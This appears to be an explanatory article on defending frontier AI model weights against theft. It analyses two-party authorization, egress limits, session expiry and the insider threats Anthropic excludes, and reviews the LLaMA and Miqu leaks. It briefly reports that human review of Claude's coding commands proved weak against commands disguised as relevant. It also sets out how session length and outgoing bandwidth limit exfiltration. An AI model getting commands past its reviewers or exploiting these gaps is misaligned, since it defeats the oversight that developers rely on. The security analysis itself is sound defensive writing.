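The last six mostly stop people who are pretending to be employees, and they work well in combination. A hacker who has tricked an engineer into revealing a password would also need the engineer's physical key, an approved computer and an approved network location. The easiest way to get all of these at once is to take over the engineer's own laptop, which the software rule makes harder. Anthropic claimed in 2025 only that its software controls block "less sophisticated" malware, so a capable state could probably still get through.

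An engineer with legitimate access already meets all of these requirements. As a developer adds controls of this kind, remote theft gets harder while theft by a privileged employee stays about as easy, so insiders account for a larger share of the remaining risk. This shift does not depend on the size of the weights.

Two-party authorization is the main control that constrains the engineer directly. In Anthropic's version, as the company described it in 2025, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires after a limited period. A dishonest employee then has to persuade or recruit a colleague, and a hacker can't access the weights with one compromised account alone.

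How much an approval requirement helps depends on how carefully people review requests. Anthropic's experience with a different kind of approval is discouraging. Its employees who use Claude to write code usually have to review any command that isn't on their approved list. In February 2026 the company judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command people review is harmless. Most users also let Claude change code and run simple commands without asking. Requests for the weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but if an engineer makes a genuine request every week, colleagues will probably stop asking many questions.

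The approver also judges the request, not what happens afterward. Once the engineer has permission, the amount at risk depends on how long it lasts and how fast data can leave:

data a thief can take per session = outgoing speed × length of the session

A 10 Gbit/s connection can carry 4.5 TB in an hour, more than most estimates of a frontier model's size. Under a limit of 100 GB a day, it could carry only about 4 GB an hour, and a 1 TB file would take 240 hours. If each approval lasted eight hours, an illustrative figure, the engineer would need 30 approvals, each with a reason and a colleague's consent. Limiting session length therefore does little by itself against theft over a fast connection, but it becomes a strong defense when the developer also limits outgoing traffic.

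The combination hurts a remote attacker even more. Privileged cloud accounts at Anthropic require a new login every hour, so a hacker using a stolen session would have to get past the login each time for ten days without the physical key, which stays with its owner. The engineer can just log in again. The calculation holds only if permission ends with the session. It fails if someone can use the hour to copy the weights to a less protected place inside the company, where the rules for the original no longer apply. Separate networks and storage restrictions are supposed to prevent that.

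Unlike an identity check, the ban on writing weights to outside storage applies to the data wherever the request comes from, so it covers even a valid employee on a valid device with valid approval. Cloud providers enforce such policies in their own systems, so an engineer can't turn one off from a laptop, but someone at the developer still has the authority to edit it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it also uses honeypots, fake systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. These work well against an intruder who is exploring the network, but much less well against an employee who already knows where the real files are.

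### The attackers Anthropic excludes

Anthropic's stricter protections aim to defeat most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. In February 2026 the company said this goal excludes state programs that specifically target it, about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build attacks around previously unknown flaws, and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by their access.

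In 2025 Anthropic called insiders without privileged access "basic", and its protections do cover them. Like a hacker, a basic insider has to obtain someone else's access rights before taking anything. An employee who can request access under two-party authorization counts as sophisticated, even though that system exists partly to restrain such employees. Anthropic evidently thinks the system makes theft harder for them but isn't prepared to promise that it would stop them.

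Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded targeted state programs and the ten or so strongest private groups because the company expected testing to confirm that the model would not greatly increase their ability to do harm. By February 2026, it justified its exclusions by the investment that stronger protection would take. The 2025 reason never fitted insiders well, and Anthropic did not apply it to them. An employee who steals the weights may publish them or sell them to someone with far less skill than a state, so the harm doesn't depend on what the employee could have done alone.

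According to ai.rud.is, the exclusions remained in August 2026, and Anthropic described no frontier developer, including itself, as currently meeting the higher bar. This is one company's judgment, reported secondhand, of competitors whose controls are mostly private. But it agrees with Thiergart's impression that at most a few developers had started on RAND's fourth level by May 2025.

Outsiders can't tell how large the remaining gap is. In February, Anthropic withheld some details about only one control on its list, two-party authorization. In August, according to the same blogger, it withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. Keeping weaknesses out of a public report is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether, for example, an engineer can approve their own request in an emergency.

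Anthropic also expects the pressure to grow. It believes that models improve faster than defenses mature, and that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as it closes cheaper ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation. Thieves would then have reason to pay more to recruit an employee, and the controls that stop impostors do little against a willing employee.

### Weights that have already leaked

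The best-known leaks of language model weights came from people outside the developer who had received the files. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on the forum 4chan. The four models had 7 to 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest takes up 130 GB and all four take up about 235 GB. Nobody has publicly established who posted the link, though the source was probably someone Meta had approved.

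In January 2024, an anonymous account posted a Mistral model known as Miqu on Hugging Face in several compressed versions. The model had about 70 billion parameters, and the largest version was under 50 GB. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that the company had distributed fairly openly. He also said the leaked copy carried a watermark, but not whether Mistral had used it to identify the source.

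An egress limit at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak, because each developer had already sent the files out on purpose. The recipients' own networks may have had no limits. A 100 GB daily cap there would have delayed Miqu's largest file by only half a day and the largest LLaMA model by 1.3 days. Kimi K3's files are 12 times the size of that LLaMA model, so these cases are weak evidence of whether someone could steal several terabytes unnoticed.

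The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are also weak evidence about employees of the leading developers. Meta had approved many recipients, none of whom had much to lose by sharing a research model, whereas an engineer who leaked a private frontier model would risk prosecution and the end of a career. Customers of the most capable private models normally receive outputs rather than weights, and Anthropic expects even the outside organizations that test its unreleased models to use its API. The leaks do support a narrower point, that control over weights weakens quickly once another organization holds a readable copy. For a closely held model, those organizations are mainly the cloud companies that run it.
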